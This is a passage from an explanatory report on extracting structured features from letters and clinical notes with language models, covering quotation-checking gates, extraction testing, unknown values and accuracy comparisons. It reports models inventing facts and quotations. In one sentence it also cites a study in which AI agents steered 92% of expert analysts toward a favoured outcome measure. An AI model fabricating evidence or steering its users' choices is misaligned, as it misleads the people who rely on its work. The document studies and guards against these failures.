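| Unsafe dwelling | Yes, no, unknown | Yes | "the bedroom wall is black with mould" | No | Unknown, flagged |

### The validation gate

The parent did not mention mould, so the model invented both the fact and the quotation. The validation gate is ordinary code that catches such errors before they reach the combining rule. It searches the letter for each quotation, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, and discards any value whose quotation is missing. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the model's output lists a chronic lung disease with the quotation "long-standing COPD", which appears nowhere in the patient's letter. The code replaces the value with null and flags the case. Without this check, the housing letter would have scored 0.85 instead of 0.62.

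*PARSE* (2025) describes a similar gate with three checks: every required field is present, every value appears in the source text, and every value has the right format. When a check fails, the code sends the model an explanation and the model tries again. Huang and colleagues allow a retry for badly formatted output but discard any value that lacks a quotation. Discarding seems safer for sensitive decisions because a retry, though it can recover a true value, also gives an invented one another chance to pass the checks.

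A genuine quotation may not support the value beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of the quotations that fell short supported part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quotation confirmed the aspirin but not the starting week. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had received. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were supported rose to 85.1%.

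These claims were full sentences with several details each, and a schema value is much simpler, so extraction should do better than 37.1%. But "We have to be out by the 30th" would still pass the search as evidence of an eviction notice, even if the tenancy had simply ended.

Quotation checks also cannot catch omissions. If the model overlooks the eviction notice and returns "unknown", there is no quotation to search for. Only a person or a second extraction can find that mistake.

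After the search, code does the arithmetic and checks whether the values are possible. Huang and colleagues have the model copy a tumour's Gleason score, such as 3+4, and their code converts the score into a grade group from 1 to 5. The code also checks that fields agree. For example, if the model reports a family history of prostate cancer, "prostate cancer" must appear in its list of the family's cancers.

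The housing office's schema requires a unit for a child's age. Suppose another parent writes that the baby is 18 months old. Code should divide by 12 and record 1.5 years. If the model returned only "18", the code would treat the baby as an adult and subtract 1.0 from the letter's log-odds. A range check that rejects an age of 240 wouldn't catch this error, because it has to accept 18.

### From features to an outcome

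The first parent's letter is now recorded as mentioning an eviction notice and a child. If the office counts the unconfirmed mould as absent, the log-odds are 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the letter counts as urgent. The next part covers better ways to treat unknown values.

Staff should read the doubtful cases themselves, and the formula helps to identify them. The rejected value in this letter cannot change the outcome, because the score is above the threshold both without an unsafe dwelling (0.62) and with one (0.85). Without the child, the two scores would be 0.38 and 0.67. The category would then depend on the rejected value, so the system should abstain and pass the letter to a person. The office might also refer any letter that scores close to the threshold.

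Finally, the system logs what it did. A useful log contains the letter's identifier, the versions of the model and prompt, the model's raw output, the quotations, any rejected values, the weights, the threshold and any change staff made to the result. The raw output matters because the final feature values alone would not show that the model had invented the mould.

### Testing the extraction

The team should test the extraction before anyone relies on the score. Huang and colleagues will run the same prompt twice on a sample of patients and measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If kappa for a field is below 0.90, they will look for ambiguity in the prompt. They will also run a second model to see how much the extracted values depend on the model.

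Two clinically trained people will then read the records of at least 200 patients and fill in the schema. The team will calculate an F1 score for each field, which is high only if most of the model's findings are right and it finds most of what is there. If a field scores below 0.80, the team will correct it by hand, remove it, or separately analyze how much it affects the results. Where the model and the two readers disagree, a third reader will decide without seeing the earlier answers, and the team will record whether the cause was an unclear document, a human error or a model error. A better prompt can fix only model errors, and no extraction method can do much better when the document is ambiguous.

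These tests are worth repeating whenever the model changes. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) tested three differently worded prompts and two sizes of GPT-5.4 on the same 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. For one field, the model chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Changing the prompt's wording changed this answer for about one summary in eight, while changing the model size changed it for nearly half. The smaller model put 44% of summaries in vague catch-all categories, compared with 26% for the larger one.

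Murin had no human labels for comparison, so the test measures disagreement and cannot show which model was right. A field with 47 categories is also much harder to keep stable than a few narrow yes/no questions.

### Choosing a combining rule

The best combining rule depends partly on how many past cases with known outcomes the office has.

| Combining rule | Past cases needed | How easy it is to read |
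|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | None to build it, some to test it locally | Very easy: staff add up points |
| Hand-written rules | None to build them, some to test them | Each rule is easy, but a large set can be hard to follow |
| Logistic regression | Roughly 15 to 60 per feature | One weight per feature, plus some arithmetic |
| Boosted trees | Usually more than logistic regression | Hard: staff need a separate method to explain each score |

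If a good published scorecard exists for the same outcome and similar people, it is the obvious choice. The scorecard then largely determines the schema, because the model has to extract exactly the items on it.

Experts can write rules where no scorecard exists. In *PRISM*, a system for patients with abdominal pain, physicians' rules produce the list of likely diagnoses. Small open language models only talk to the patient and pick out medical terms. On 322 simulated cases, the correct diagnosis was among the system's top five 85–100% of the time, compared with 65% for the best small model alone. Simulated patients may describe their symptoms more neatly than real ones do. A stronger language model alone might also do as well as the system.

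The lower end of the range for logistic regression is Dawes's estimate for beating equal weights. The upper end comes from Huang and colleagues, who calculate how many patients they need to keep overfitting small, so that the weights should work nearly as well on new patients as on the old ones. For 20 or more predictors, with cancer in about a third of cases, their minimum is about 1,200 patients, or 60 per predictor. At that rate, the three-feature housing rule would need about 180 letters with known outcomes.

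Boosted trees usually need more data because they also estimate cut-offs and interactions between features. They make the most sense when an office has thousands of past cases and good reason to think that the effect of one feature depends heavily on another.

### Experts, models and an older idea

Machine-learning researchers call a system that bases its predictions only on named features a concept bottleneck model. In early versions, which worked on images, a network first predicted concepts that people had labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicted the species from those concepts alone. As Butler and colleagues note, later versions for text no longer needed people to define and label the concepts in advance. In CHiLL (2023), a language model answered experts' questions about clinical notes, and a linear model took the answers as inputs. In text bottleneck models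 (also 2023), a language model proposed the concepts as well. ICE-T (2024) turned a model's answers to a set of simple questions into inputs for an ordinary classifier. Malberg and colleagues (2024) also automated the choice of features in *FELIX*, and reported better results than word counts, embeddings and direct prediction on five text tasks.

When experts write the features, each one has a defensible reason. A housing officer, for example, includes eviction notices because the law gives tenants a limited time to act. But experts include only what occurs to them, so they may overlook a fact that predicts the outcome well.

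Balek and colleagues built two workflows, using language models that are now old. In the first, they chose seven properties of scientific abstracts themselves, including rigor, novelty and grammar, and Llama 2 13B filled in the values. Two of the properties, research type and discipline, had many categories, so the seven properties became 62 features. In the second, GPT-4o received a description of the dataset, a definition of the outcome and 40 random rows. It then proposed the features and wrote a prompt for each one, and GPT-4o mini filled in the values.

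The table gives the share of test cases classified correctly. The baseline either guesses at random or always picks the most common category. "Word counts" means a classifier trained on the words themselves, with extra weight on distinctive ones.

| Task | Baseline | Word counts | Features chosen by people | Features proposed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a coronavirus paper is highly cited | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
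| Experts' grade for a paper, from 1 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Bank customer's request, 77 types | 0.01 | 0.77 | Not tested | 0.59 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.87 | Not tested | 0.65 |
| Type of food hazard | 0.37 | 0.91 | Not tested | 0.93 |

On the two tasks where both were tried, features chosen by people did slightly better than features chosen by a model, though different models filled in the values. Neither clearly beat word counts. A short list of features can lose detail, as in the bank task, where it is hard to separate 77 kinds of request with a few general questions.

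The hate speech result is less bad than it looks. Most sentences in that dataset are not hateful, so a classifier that never reports hate speech is right 87% of the time. The word-count classifier caught only 14% of the hateful sentences, while the one with named features caught 54% but also produced many false alarms.

The food hazard result is less impressive than it looks. One of the two features most closely associated with the answer was "hazard type", which Balek and colleagues describe as the model's own attempt at the category. The classifier was therefore partly repeating a direct prediction. (The part on whether a model can still decide through its features returns to this problem.)

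A feature with a sensible name may not measure what people expect. Balek and colleagues showed 41 people the proposed features, and 77 of the 100 had an average relevance of at least 3 out of 5. But the respondents were judging descriptions, so they could not tell whether the model applied them correctly. When the team compared Llama 2's "grammar" feature with an ordinary grammar checker, the correlation was only 0.14. The model's grammar scores still correlated 0.22 with the experts' grades, while the checker's scores had no relationship with them. The model's feature was probably measuring something else about the writing.

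### Revising the features against errors

Balek and colleagues' model proposed its features once and never learned which of them worked. Butler and colleagues added feedback. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the task, the categories and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes/no features.
2. The same model answers all ten questions for every training case.
3. Code fits a logistic regression and scores it by five-fold cross-validation: it trains on four fifths of the cases, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been the test set.
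4. Code calculates each feature's weight, how often the answer is "yes" in each category, and how much the accuracy changes without that feature. It also collects misclassified cases and the categories that the classifier confuses most often.
5. The language model receives these results, along with any lists that have failed since the last improvement. It keeps the most important features and replaces the others.
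6. The new list replaces the old one only if its cross-validation score is higher. Otherwise the old list stays, and the loop returns to step 5.

Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds on each of three tasks. Most of the improvement came from the first few successful revisions, and they recommend five to ten rounds. Ten rounds with 500 cases take about 5,000 calls to the model. After that, each new case needs one call, the same as direct prediction.

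The table gives average accuracy over three random splits of the data, in per cent.

| Task | Word counts | Features proposed once | Revised features | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, 4 categories | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion in online comments, 7 categories | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk, 2 categories | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Direct prediction did clearly better on news, where labels such as "sports" and "business" need no explanation. Revising the features didn't help there either. The difference on emotion is too small to show which method is better, because each test set had only about 100 comments, so a gap of 2.3 points is just two or three comments.

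The credit gap is far too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence about extracting features from text, because the cases were tables of numbers from credit reports that the researchers had converted into words. The revised feature with the most weight was whether "net fraction of revolving burden", roughly the share of available credit in use, was above 40, which ordinary code could check. The revised features had also benefited from hundreds of labelled cases, while the model making direct predictions was given none. The experiment mainly shows that cut-offs learned from outcomes work better than predictions made without labelled examples.

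Butler and colleagues counted the direct model's predictions in each category and found a bias towards calling borrowers risky, which the overall accuracy of 50.7% did not show. Half of the borrowers in the test set were risky, but the direct model labelled 81% of all borrowers "at risk". With the revised features, performance was similar for risky and non-risky borrowers.

Detecting this bias doesn't require readable features, although Butler and colleagues credit them with exposing it. Anyone with labelled cases can count a classifier's predictions by category, even if the classifier is a black box. The features help explain the bias once it is found, because a credit officer can look at the ten definitions and their weights and see which feature is causing the false alarms.

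Feedback from errors favors any feature that predicts the recorded outcome, including one that stands in for ethnicity or reflects an old prejudice. Butler and colleagues say that their credit rules would need checks for this before anyone used them. Someone still has to read the final list and remove such features, even if they improve the score.

### When the model proposes the scoring rules

A language model can also propose the rule for combining features, and data from past cases can be used to filter its proposals. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that produces short medical checklists. Each rule in a checklist is worth one point, and a patient with enough points counts as high-risk.

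GPT-5 proposes rules in a restricted format, such as a cut-off for a blood test or a change over time. It receives descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patient's record. Code then tests the rules on patient data and keeps only those that have some predictive value on their own and do not flag nearly the same patients as a rule already in the pool. A second language model can reject rules that make no medical sense, but cannot add or change any. A third assembles checklists from the remaining rules, and code keeps the checklist that performs best on validation patients and sets its threshold.

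One of the resulting checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that damages the lungs. A patient gets a point for each of the following:

- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected level
- lung function at or below 30% of the expected level
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

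Two points mean high risk. Anyone whose lung function is at or below 30% also meets the 50% rule, and so scores two points on lung function alone. One-point rules can therefore give some facts extra weight without multiplication.

Across eight hospital prediction tasks, these checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and decision trees 0.73, so the simpler format reduced performance very little. When the researchers removed the checks and let a language model write the checklist freely, the average fell to 0.59. Most of the performance evidently depends on testing the proposals against patient data, rather than on the model's medical knowledge alone.

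Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also asked 18 clinicians to compare their checklists with scores that used other whole-number weights, assuming equal accuracy. The clinicians judged the checklists easier to apply at the bedside in 71% of comparisons. The study used structured hospital data, so applying the finished checklist doesn't require a language model. An office that works from letters would need one to extract the facts, and would have to test the rules again on the extracted values, including the wrong ones.

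### Choosing what to predict

A well-tested list of features can still be used to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose the housing office trains its rule to predict which families lost their homes. Of 100 past letters that mentioned an eviction notice, staff rushed help to 80 families, and 4 of them lost their homes anyway. Of the 20 families left in the queue, 10 lost their homes. The office wants to know what happens if it does nothing, and the rate for the families it left waiting was 50%. Across all 100 families the rate was only 14%, which makes an eviction notice look fairly safe.

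Statisticians write the outcome as Y, the features as X, and the past decision as T, with T = 1 if the office intervened and T = 0 if it did not. Y(0) is what would have happened without help. The office wants the average of Y(0) for people with features X, but a model trained on all past cases estimates the average of Y. Under certain assumptions, there is a simple correction:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

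The office should train only on the cases where it did not intervene. This works if some families with each combination of features went without help, and if the recorded features cover everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. If staff left those 20 families waiting because they sounded less desperate, even 50% is too low an estimate for the whole group.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models detect this problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten example rows, and had them write code for a predictive model. The tasks covered child welfare, health care and job training. In child welfare, the code was supposed to estimate the risk that someone would refer a child again within six months if staff did not investigate.

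Without a hint, six models tested in August 2026 got this right in none of the child welfare or health care responses and in 20% of the job training ones. Five newer models, tested in September, got it right in 23% of the child welfare responses, 2% of the health care ones and 78% of the job training ones. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because the dataset is well known in research on this problem.

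The newer models' responses often mentioned the difficulty without solving it. In 57% of their child welfare responses, the explanation noted that past decisions affect the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of those responses included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, but the warning would help only an analyst who read it and acted on it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study that gives some cause for concern, in which researchers gave AI agents random instructions to favour a particular outcome measure, and 92% of expert analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

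Results improved greatly when the prompt briefly explained, in plain language, how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. With this context, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. The older models still failed often, and succeeded only about half the time with the shortest version of the explanation. Two of the three datasets were synthetic, and the researchers assessed the code without running it. Still, current models seem able to handle this problem once someone describes it. For the housing office, that has to be a person who knows which families got help and why.

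## What should the system do when the text does not say?

The parent's letter does not describe the condition of the flat, yet the housing office scored the dwelling as safe after the validation gate discarded the invented mould. This did no harm in the parent's case, but it could change the result for other letters. "The parent did not mention mould" and "the parent wrote that the flat is in good repair" are different findings, and only the second rules out a dangerous flat.

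A yes/no schema can't distinguish "no" from "not stated". Suppose a tenant writes only, "I got an eviction notice on Monday and I don't know what to do." The model can't record that the letter doesn't mention children or the condition of the flat, so it enters "no" for both. The letter scores 0.38, the same as one from a tenant who writes that they live alone in a sound flat. If this tenant has a child, the score should be at least 0.62, which is above the 0.5 threshold. Staff who check the record later will see two "no" entries and won't be able to tell that the information was missing.

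Such gaps are common because writers often don't know what the reader needs. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who handle a legal case without a lawyer may omit a fact because they don't realise it matters. A tenant who doesn't know that the office gives priority to families has little reason to mention their four-year-old child.

### Reading silence as "no"

Some well-known tests of language models make the mistake of treating a missing answer as a "no". *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can calculate 55 common medical scores from patient notes. Notes drawn from public collections were kept only if they contained every number a score needed and at least half of its inputs overall. If a note did not mention a yes/no item, such as a history of liver disease, the test's code assumed that the patient did not have it, so a model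 that answered "the note does not say" would be marked wrong.

It can be reasonable to treat an unrecorded finding as normal, because medical staff often write down only what is abnormal. *What is Hiding in Medicine's Dark Matter?* (2024) examined 56,042 patient records and found that measurements such as pulse and temperature were missing more often than expected when the first assessment of the patient was normal. Items also tended to be missing together. If each of eight items had gone missing independently, about 514 records would have lacked all eight, but 18,221 did. A missing item can therefore be evidence that a finding is normal, but this convention wrongly treats that evidence as certain for every item and every patient.

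### Working out which scores are still possible

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, proposes a method that keeps silence separate from denial until the end. It starts with three-valued extraction, in which the language model records each fact as present, absent or unknown. The system then works as follows:

1. The model gives a quotation and a confidence level for each fact it records as present or absent.
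2. Code changes a value to "unknown" if its quotation does not appear in the note, and converts units.
3. Code calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible, given the unknowns.
4. If every possible score falls in the same category, the system reports that category and asks nothing.
5. Otherwise, it asks a clinician about one unknown that could change the category, and returns to step 3 with the answer.
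6. If no available answer can settle the category, the system abstains.

For a single threshold θ, the facts settle the category if the lowest possible score is at least θ or the highest is below θ. Otherwise, the category stays open.

The HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Suppose the note documents everything except troponin, and the other items add up to 2 points. The total could be anything from 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the system asks for the troponin result. With 0 documented points the total can't exceed 2, the patient is at low risk whatever the result, and the system doesn't ask. The same reasoning covers every other total:

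| Points without troponin | Possible totals | Possible categories | Ask for troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 | Low | No |
| 2 or 3 | 2 to 5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 or 6 | 5 to 8 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 7 to 10 | High | No |

"No" in the last column means only that troponin can't change the HEART category. A doctor may well want the result for other reasons.

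The housing rule works the same way. The letter from the tenant who mentioned only an eviction notice has a probability of urgency between 0.38 and 0.85, so the office should ask a question, perhaps whether a child lives in the home. If the answer is yes, the range narrows to 0.62–0.85, and the office can treat the letter as urgent without asking about the flat. If the answer is no, the range narrows to 0.38–0.67, and the office has to ask about the flat.

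One weakness of the method is that it treats unlikely possibilities like likely ones. PERC, a checklist for ruling out a blood clot in the lungs, clears a patient only if all eight items are clear. If a note doesn't mention coughing up blood and nothing else on the list is wrong, the system must ask, even though Vera Zúñiga assumed that only 3% of such patients would have that symptom. A service could skip questions that have less than, say, a 1% chance of changing the category, but it would need trustworthy probabilities and would occasionally miss someone.

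### A test on 1,200 invented patients

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested the method on 200 synthetic patients for each of six medical calculators. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the patient's note, and the sample was balanced so that half of the notes lacked enough information to determine the category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which included traps such as readings from an earlier visit. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program that knew the true values answered questions in place of a clinician.

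The bounds method was compared with three others. The first asked about every missing input. The second used the same code as the bounds method but treated missing inputs as normal, as in MedCalc-Bench. The third was an unrestricted agent using Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than Haiku. It read the note, asked its own questions, could run the calculator, and chose when to answer.

The first four result columns below are for a clinician who answered correctly, but troponin results were not ready in 10% of cases. The last column is for a "noisy" clinician, who could not answer 10% of questions, got 5% wrong and often gave a rough range instead of a number. Abstentions count as errors in the accuracy figures.

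| Method | Accuracy | Questions per case | Questions that could not matter | Patients put in too low a category | Accuracy with noisy clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Bounds method | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 8.5% | 88.0% |
| Unrestricted agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 83.5% |

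The bounds method was as accurate as asking about everything and used about half as many questions. Treating missing inputs as normal put about 100 of the 1,200 patients in too low a risk category, while each of the other methods did so for about one patient.

Treating missing as normal appears better in the last column because of how the study counts abstentions. A system that asks few questions gets few "I don't know" answers, so it rarely has to abstain. When the system that treated missing as normal did answer, it was right only 89–91% of the time across the two noisy conditions, compared with about 97% for the bounds method, and it still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category. Comparisons of systems that can abstain should include how often they answer and how often those answers are right, as well as overall accuracy.

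With a reliable clinician, the agent was as accurate as the bounds method and needed only slightly more questions. On 559 notes rewritten with typos, abbreviations and copied text, it was right 99.8% of the time, against 98.6% for the bounds method with Haiku. The gap probably comes from the model that read the notes, because the bounds method reached 99.5% with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that runs on a laptop. The agent fell behind only with the noisy clinician, where it answered 2.7% of cases before the facts had settled the category, which the code never did.

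The harm from treating missing inputs as normal depends on the sample. When Vera Zúñiga drew new patients without balancing them, this approach was right 96.4% of the time with 10% of inputs missing and 82.4% of the time with half missing. The study removed inputs at random, whereas real staff tend to leave out normal findings, so the approach should do somewhat less harm in a hospital than in this test.

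### Can a model tell "no" from "not mentioned"?

The bounds method only works if the extractor marks an input as "unknown" when the text doesn't mention it. Haiku wrongly recorded an unmentioned input as absent about once in every 45 cases, which explains most of its few errors. Qwen made a safer kind of mistake. It marked 17% of explicitly ruled-out findings as "unknown", so the system asked about them. That raised the number of questions from 0.92 to 1.23 per case and left accuracy at 99.8%. It is much better for an extractor to mark too many inputs as "unknown" than to mark too many as absent.

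Real hospital documents are harder. In the test of GPT-5.4 on discharge summaries, Murin also had the model fill in 17 fields, such as whether the patient was in shock, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Three differently worded prompts often gave different answers, but only 1.9% of the disagreements were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". The larger version of the model was no more consistent than the smaller one.

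If an office merged "no" and "not documented", those 68.6% of disagreements would disappear and its extraction would look far more reliable. But merging them would hide the model's uncertainty about whether the note had ruled something out, without reducing it. It would be better to define in the prompt what counts as a denial and test that definition on labelled notes.

A shared task in 2026 also showed how hard it is to handle missing information. Teams had to fill in a form about emergency patients with breathing trouble, and the right answer for most items was "unknown". *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) describes a system in which MedGemma-27B first decided whether the note contained any information on an item, and extracted a value only if it did. This raised the F1 score (out of 1), averaged over the possible answers, from 0.33 to 0.42 in development, and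 adding worked examples raised it to 0.60. The winning entry in English scored 0.68 on the final test.

### What real case reports leave out

Vera Zúñiga also ran the extraction on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% of the reports contained enough facts to settle the category. The share was 90% for PERC, but 19% for the Wells score, which also concerns blood clots in the lungs, and 13% for HEART. These figures are rough, because 60% of the reports in another set of 20 for HEART settled the category, and because doctors write case reports to describe unusual patients, not to support a triage score.

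The study also found that treating missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's category 69% of the time overall and 22% of the time for HEART. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The code reproduced every HEART label when it received the benchmark's annotated inputs, so the mismatches must come from Haiku and the annotators reading the same report differently. Unlike the 52% figure, the rates also depend on the benchmark's labels, many of which are doubtful. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimated in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or impossible to compute from the note. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20 errors in the calculators' code, including one in HEART. Vera Zúñiga used a later, verified release, but warns that errors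 remain.

For about 7% of the reports, the benchmark's category lay outside the range the code calculated, mainly because of errors in extracting HEART inputs. The range is guaranteed to contain the right answer only if the extracted facts are correct.

### Do language models notice when a case is undecided?

Code is needed to recognise open cases partly because language models do not do it reliably. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 94 short cases based on 16 medical scores. The models could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that it was impossible to tell. With complete information, they were right at least 93% of the time. When facts were missing but the answer was still certain, they were right 80–100% of the time with a plain prompt. When the missing facts left the answer open, they were right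 only 11–64% of the time.

The team classified the 125 errors that the models made when asked to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model filled in a plausible value for a missing fact, often by assuming that an unmentioned problem was absent. In 18, the model treated the missing fact as a reason to abstain or to choose the more severe answer.

In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, a prompt that warned strongly against mistakes made all eight models better at recognising open cases, and only two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, became worse at the cases with a certain answer. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstention.

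Newer models do much better if they have time to reason. In *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), models saw two incomplete cases and had to pick the one with enough information for a decision. GPT-5.5 picked wrongly 34.2% of the time without reasoning and 1.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. The team then added one fact to the other case that was relevant but didn't settle it. Even with reasoning, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, as if more facts meant a more certain answer. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, which could be chance.

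Picking one of two options is easier than deciding to withhold an answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites 2025 research which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for more information and handing the case to a clinician. The models did not all agree on the action in 137 of 200 cases, so which cases reached a clinician would depend heavily on the hospital's choice of model.

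The trend suggests that this weakness will shrink, and the Opus 5.5 agent showed almost none of it when the clinician was reliable. For a published scorecard, though, there is little reason to wait for better models. A few lines of code can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals, give the same answer every time, and show staff exactly which missing fact matters.

### When nobody can answer

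Questions help only if someone can answer them in time. The tenant may not pick up the phone, and a laboratory may need an hour for a troponin result. The system then has to abstain and refer the case elsewhere, such as to a member of staff who reads the whole letter.

If the case can't wait for that, Vera Zúñiga recommends falling back to the highest-risk category that is still possible. With this rule and a noisy clinician, the bounds method put 9.6–12.9% of patients in too high a category. It put at most 0.5% in too low a category, compared with at least 8.4% when missing values were counted as normal. In this sample, the fallback caused at most about 1.6 needless escalations for every patient it kept out of too low a category, which most emergency departments would probably accept.

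Vera Zúñiga calls over-referral "the safe direction", which is true for the patient but not always for everyone else. Watanabe and colleagues point out in the ClinDet-Bench paper that excessive caution leads to unnecessary tests and delays treatment. A safeguarding team or a housing office should therefore choose its fallback the way it chooses its decision threshold, by weighing the harms of both errors.

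The fallback also stops being useful if the text leaves out too much. If a hospital applied it to the 584 case reports and nobody could answer questions, the hospital would assign 48% of the reports to the highest category still possible. For HEART, the share would be 87%. When almost every patient moves up, a priority list no longer helps the hospital decide whom to see first. The office should track how often its system abstains and which fact is usually missing. If half of all letters don't mention children, adding a question about children to the application form will help more than any improvement to the model.

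Ye and colleagues sensibly suggest that benchmarks give systems credit for abstaining when the note can't support an answer, but strictly limit abstention in normal cases. Without those limits, a system could score well by passing all the difficult work to people.

### Missing values in a trained classifier

A scorecard usually has no rule for "unknown", but a statistical model can learn one. One option is to estimate the missing value. Suppose 30% of tenants who don't mention a child turn out to have one. For a tenant with an eviction notice and a sound flat, the average probability of urgency is 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.45. This is a good estimate for the group as a whole, and better than assuming that none of them has a child. But each tenant's actual score is either 0.38 without a child or 0.62 with one, and the threshold lies between the two. A phone call to the tenant would establish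 which score applies.

Another option is to give "unknown" its own weight, so that the regression learns how missing information related to outcomes in past cases, but the weight then depends on what the people who wrote the records tended to leave out. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Staff had not recorded normal heart rates, and the dataset stored them as zero, so the model learned that a heart rate of zero carried the lowest risk. It had no data for rates between 38 and 125, the range that includes healthy people, and it added 0.22 to the risk score for rates in that range.

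That model could predict well as long as the hospital kept storing normal heart rates as zero. But if the hospital then added a language model that found "pulse 80" in the nurses' notes and replaced the zero with 80, the patient's predicted risk would go up even though the new value was correct. An office that introduces a language model as its extractor should therefore retrain the combining rule on that extractor's values, including the unknowns.

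## Does restricting the model cost accuracy?

With unlimited past cases to learn from, restricting the model to extracting features could lower accuracy but never raise it. The combining rule g receives only the features f(x), while a system with the whole letter x could work out the same features and also use the rest of the letter.

Restricting the model can raise or lower accuracy, and experiments have found both. A system trained on only a few hundred letters can easily mistake an accident of wording for a warning sign, and limiting it to a short list of sensible features prevents many such mistakes. A language model that gives verdicts without any past cases lacks information about how cases usually turn out in that office.

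In many of these experiments, the rule that combines the extracted features learns from labelled cases (past cases with known outcomes), while the model that decides directly receives none. If extraction is then more accurate, the labelled cases may be the reason. A fair comparison gives both sides the same labelled cases, and ideally the same text and language model.

### Predicting haemorrhage after birth

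Heavy bleeding after birth (postpartum haemorrhage) is a leading cause of death among mothers. In *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*, Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of predicting it from records that ended three days before the mother came in to give birth. They trained both on the same 15,399 deliveries in one American hospital network and tested them on 4,593 later deliveries.

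For direct prediction, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by training it further on labelled notes to predict haemorrhage. For extraction, they trained a model of the same size to fill in a fixed list of features, such as a previous caesarean. A logistic regression or boosted-tree model then combined these features with the hospital's structured data, such as laboratory results and diagnosis codes. A third method used the structured data alone.

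Woo and colleagues defined haemorrhage in two ways, by the amount of blood lost and by treatments such as transfusion. The table gives the AUROC for each method. Where there are two figures, they cover the different combining rules and, in the last column, both definitions.

| Method | Cross-validation, bleeding that needed treatment | Cross-validation, blood loss | Later deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
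| Structured data alone | 0.71–0.73 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Extracted features and structured data | 0.79–0.81 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Direct prediction from notes | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.80 |

Direct prediction scored higher in every comparison, by 0.01 to 0.04 on the later deliveries. Both methods had the same labels, and the extraction method also had laboratory results that the direct model lacked, so this is good evidence that the restriction itself reduced accuracy somewhat.

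The notes may have contained useful facts that nobody had put on the list. The fine-tuned model may also have picked up signals that have little to do with the patient, such as the habits of a particular clinic. An advantage based on such signals would probably disappear in another hospital network, and a test within one network can't rule out this explanation.

Extraction still recovered much of the useful information in the notes. For bleeding that needed treatment, the structured data alone scored 0.65–0.66 on the later deliveries, and adding the extracted features raised this to at least 0.76.

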